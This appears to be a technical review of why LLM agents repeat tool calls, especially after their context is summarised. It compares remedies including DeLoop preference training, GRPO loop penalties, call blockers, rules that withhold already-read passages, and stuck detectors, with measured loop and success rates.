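$$(\kappa(a_t), o_t) = (\kappa(a_i), o_i) \quad \text{for some } i < t$$

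A looping action is therefore an exact repeat. The loop rate is the share of attempts with at least one looping action.

Most of the experiments use CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. In one task, the agent must count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server and gets the coordinates (3, 0). It later runs the same search twice more and gets the same result, because it had not marked that server as visited. It eventually marks the server, so the search can move on to another.

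The method turns this episode into a training pair. The rejected action is the repeated search, and the chosen action is the first later one that is neither a looping action nor the same call, here the marking of the server. Both share the history x that preceded the repeated search. Training minimises the DPO loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

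where y⁺ is the chosen action, y⁻ the rejected one, π_ref the model before training, and σ the logistic function. The loss falls as the chosen action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Building the pairs requires no reward and no correct answers, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from attempts that failed.

### Why agents loop more after a summary

Long tasks can exceed an agent's context, so the surrounding software often replaces older steps with a summary. When Chen and colleagues summarised the history at 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-8B's loop rate rose from 29.0% to 57.3%. At 2,048 tokens it reached 64.7%.

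Agents loop partly because they lack a record of their earlier calls. When researchers sampled an agent's next action at 300 points just after a summary, it repeated its latest call in 3.3% of samples if the record of that call was present and in 48.8% if it was missing. But even with summaries that listed every executed call, loop rates were still between 52.0% and 62.7%, and in 25.2% of attempts the agent repeated a call that was still in its context verbatim.

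Attempts with loops also fail more often. For Qwen3-8B, the failure rates were 85% with a loop and 68% without one, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro they were 48% and 12%. Hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures, so these gaps do not show how much stopping the loops would lower the failure rate.

### A loop penalty against preference training

Chen and colleagues also used the detector as a penalty in GRPO. The next table compares the results for Qwen3-8B on 300 held-out tasks. All the trained agents worked with summaries.

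| Training | Loop rate | Task success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.23 |
| None, with summaries | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by task success | 34.7% | 25.7% | 10.99 |
| GRPO, one loop-based reward per attempt | 47.3% | 25.3% | 13.53 |
| GRPO, penalty on each looping action | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.39 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.67 |

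A single reward for the whole attempt left the loop rate at 47.3%, while a penalty on the repeated step itself reduced it to 15.0%. Most repetition penalties in search agents, however, apply to the whole attempt.

The gap between the penalty's 15.0% loop rate and DeLoop's 6.1% is less informative. The penalty result comes from one run, while the DeLoop result is an average of three. Chen and colleagues chose DeLoop's β = 0.05 from five values on a separate set of tasks, but they do not report the size of the penalty or whether they tuned it. DeLoop's loop rate was 17.3% with β at 0.01 and 17.7% with β at 0.1, both slightly worse than the penalty's. A better-tuned penalty might therefore close much of the gap.

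A closer test found almost no difference between DeLoop and the penalty. The researchers stopped each agent at 250 points where the untrained model had looped, then recorded its next action. The untrained agent repeated the looping action in 15.6% of cases, the DeLoop agent in 6.0%, and the agent trained with the penalty in 5.6%. Both trained agents gave their final answer more often, in 24.0% of cases with DeLoop and 26.0% with the penalty, compared with 3.6% for the untrained agent. Neither kind of training made the recorded escape from the loop more common.

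Both methods thus teach the agent to answer sooner and, like per-call penalties, risk making it answer too soon. When Chen and colleagues raised DeLoop's learning rate to 3 × 10⁻⁵, the loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and its success rate dropped to 19.3%. At the standard setting, answering early did no measurable harm. On the 164 tasks where the DeLoop agent answered within four steps on average, it solved 30.1%, the same share as the untrained agent, in 2.7 steps instead of 13.0.

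In steps 5 to 9 of each attempt, the share of looping actions fell from 22.3% to 4.1%, so shorter attempts do not explain the whole reduction in loops either. Near-duplicate calls also fell, from 34.3% of actions to 19.0%, so the agent did not simply replace exact repeats with slightly altered ones.

Chen and colleagues did not include a comparison with GRPO trained on task success alone, which seems to have worked for LiteResearcher. They argue that this reward arrives only once per attempt, and that even rewarding each step for matching a known correct action produced useful differences in just 2.7% of groups. But matching one particular action is a different test from solving the task, and an agent that solves a quarter of its tasks might produce many groups with both successes and failures.

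### Larger models and other environments

For larger models, Chen and colleagues collected pairs from each model's own attempts. The last column gives the success rate of the untrained model with its full history.

| Model | Loop rate, before and after | Task success, before and after | Success, full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 31.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5% |
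| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 46.7% |

The two larger models regained most of the success they had lost to summarising. Qwen3-14B gained about as much as expected if loops caused failures. Its attempts failed 23 percentage points more often with a loop than without one, and training removed loops from about 31% of attempts, so the expected gain is roughly 7 points. The same calculation for Qwen3-8B gives an expected gain of about 9 points, but the actual gain was 0.8.

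Another run weakens the causal explanation even for the 14B model. When trained on 8,000 pairs from Qwen3-8B instead of 2,331 of its own, the model looped less (9.3%) but solved only 44.3% of tasks, slightly fewer than before training. Fewer loops therefore do not guarantee more successes. The penalty was tested only on Qwen3-8B, so its effect on larger models is unknown.

The effect was weaker in most other environments. These tests used DeLoop-Mix, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on an additional 4,635 pairs from other tasks. On CodeGym, the model had a loop rate of 10.1% and a success rate of 30.3%.

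| Environment | Loop rate, before and after | Task success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 55.2% → 27.6% | 37.3% → 38.1% |
| Open-AgentRL (similar tasks, different software) | 79.0% → 73.5% | 43.9% → 45.5% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 73.7% → 40.9% | 7.0% → 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld (simple experiments) | 96.5% → 83.5% | 3.5% → 1.5% |

Each environment has its own rule for detecting repeats, so loop rates can't be compared between rows. The first two environments also supplied some of the training pairs, although the test games were new. Even so, Open-AgentRL showed the smallest reduction.

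Web research was an exception. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions about a fixed collection of web pages, DeLoop-Mix cut the loop rate from 22.4% to 1.2% with no loss of accuracy. DeLoop trained only on CodeGym pairs lowered it to 6.4%. Preference training therefore looks like a serious alternative to a repetition penalty for search agents, at least for exact repeats.

### Blocking the call

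A blocker stops a repeated call from running and returns the earlier result with a warning. It changes the environment but not the model's parameters, so it can limit the resources a loop uses without teaching the agent anything lasting.

Chen and colleagues measured this by counting the calls that the agent proposed, including those the blocker refused:

| Agent (Qwen3-8B with summaries) | Tasks with a proposed repeat | Tasks with an executed loop | Steps per task | Task success |
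|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.8% | 57.3% | 15.00 | 25.1% |
| Untrained, with blocker | 71.3% | 5.7% | 14.71 | 25.3% |
| DeLoop | 13.6% | 6.1% | 4.67 | 25.9% |
| DeLoop, with blocker | 13.7% | 1.3% | 4.84 | 27.7% |

The blocker prevented executed loops as well as DeLoop did. But the untrained agent kept proposing repeats and took almost as many steps as before. The model still had to write every refused call, so the blocker saved no tokens (24,900 per task, against 23,900 without it). A blocker is therefore worth having when calls are expensive, as with paid searches, but it does little to reduce the cost of running the model.

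A blocker also acts before the call runs, so it can't check whether the result has changed. In the server example, repeating the search becomes useful once the agent marks the server, but a blocker that compares only the calls would return the old coordinates. This problem doesn't arise with a fixed document collection.

### Hiding what the agent has already read

Other designs let the agent search again but withhold text it has already seen. This is useful because search engines don't take the agent's history into account. *ITER* (2026) reports that, across four search systems, 54.9% of the documents an agent opened appeared again in a later search. Not all of these repeats were redundant, because a new question can make an old document relevant again.

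*A-RAG* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of the passages the agent has opened. If the agent requests one again, the reading tool returns only the notice "This chunk has been read before". The repeated request still uses one of the agent's limited turns, but it doesn't add the passage's roughly 1,000 tokens to the context again. The rule doesn't cover searches, which can return the same short extracts as before.

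*CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to search results. The agent sees an extract's text the first time a search returns it. If a later search returns the same extract, the agent sees only a short reference with the title and rank. A different extract from the same document still appears in full.

Both rules depend on the agent still being able to see the earlier text. In these two systems it can, because the software never removes old results from the context. If the software summarised the history, as in the CodeGym experiments, the notice would refer to a passage the agent could no longer read, and the rule would keep the agent from retrieving the evidence again.

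*TRACE* (Bian, Puren and Cafiero, 2026) goes further and removes documents from the search results. Its agent looks for sources in French parliamentary debates and newspapers from 1887, and it must judge every passage it retrieves. Accepting a passage removes the whole document from later results, while rejecting one removes only that passage, because another part of a long document may still be relevant. The agent can also put an uncertain passage on hold and reconsider it at the end.

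Removing old documents makes even a reworded query useful, since the next search has to return something else. But a wrong rejection is hard to undo. Bian and colleagues found that the agent most often missed a relevant document because it had retrieved the document and judged it irrelevant, which accounted for 36.8% of misses. The option to hold a passage is meant to reduce such errors, but adding it raised the share of relevant documents in the top ten results by only half a percentage point.

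TRACE also skips duplicate queries, tells the agent why, and does not count them against the agent's step budget. That exemption alone would let a stuck agent repeat a query forever, so TRACE ends the loop after two identical searches in a row.

None of these three systems trains the model, and none of the papers tests the effect of its rule against repeated text separately. Such a rule can affect learning if it is in place during reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues trained Harness-1 in an environment that leaves out passages whose identifier the agent has already seen or whose content is nearly identical to an earlier passage. A repeated search there uses up a turn and returns little or nothing new, but no one has tested whether this makes the trained model propose fewer repeated searches.

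### Stuck detectors

A stuck detector allows some repetition and intervenes if the repetition continues. Designs differ in what they compare and how long they wait. The software in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) counts consecutive calls to the same tool with identical arguments. It inserts a reminder after five such calls and ends the run at eight if they keep failing in the same way. Reading the next page of a file resets the count because the arguments change.

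Such a counter misses an agent that alternates between two calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector that catches this pattern by looking for repeated calls anywhere among the last 20. The developers added it because a limit on the total number of steps caught loops too late. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026), a detector that compared only tool names could not tell a loop from sensible repeated use of the same tool.

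The evidence on reminders is mixed. *RADAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for genetic analysis, reports that a reminder stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases. In the CodeGym experiments, a reminder left the number of steps almost unchanged (14.85 instead of 15.00), and success fell slightly, from 25.1% to 23.7%. Asking the model to criticise its own work before continuing did no better. (The loop rate is a poor measure of these interventions, because an attempt already counts as looping by the time the detector reacts.)

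The two kinds of loop were probably different. RADAgent's model tended to repeat a call after finishing its task, so the reminder only had to make it write a summary. The CodeGym agent usually still had work to do and needed to find a different action, which a reminder doesn't supply.

Ending the attempt always stops the loop, but it also cuts off some attempts that would have succeeded. About 15% of Qwen3-8B's looping attempts on CodeGym eventually succeeded. When Chen and colleagues ended each attempt as soon as the detector flagged a loop, the average number of steps fell from 15.00 to 13.08, and task success fell from 25.1% to 21.7%.
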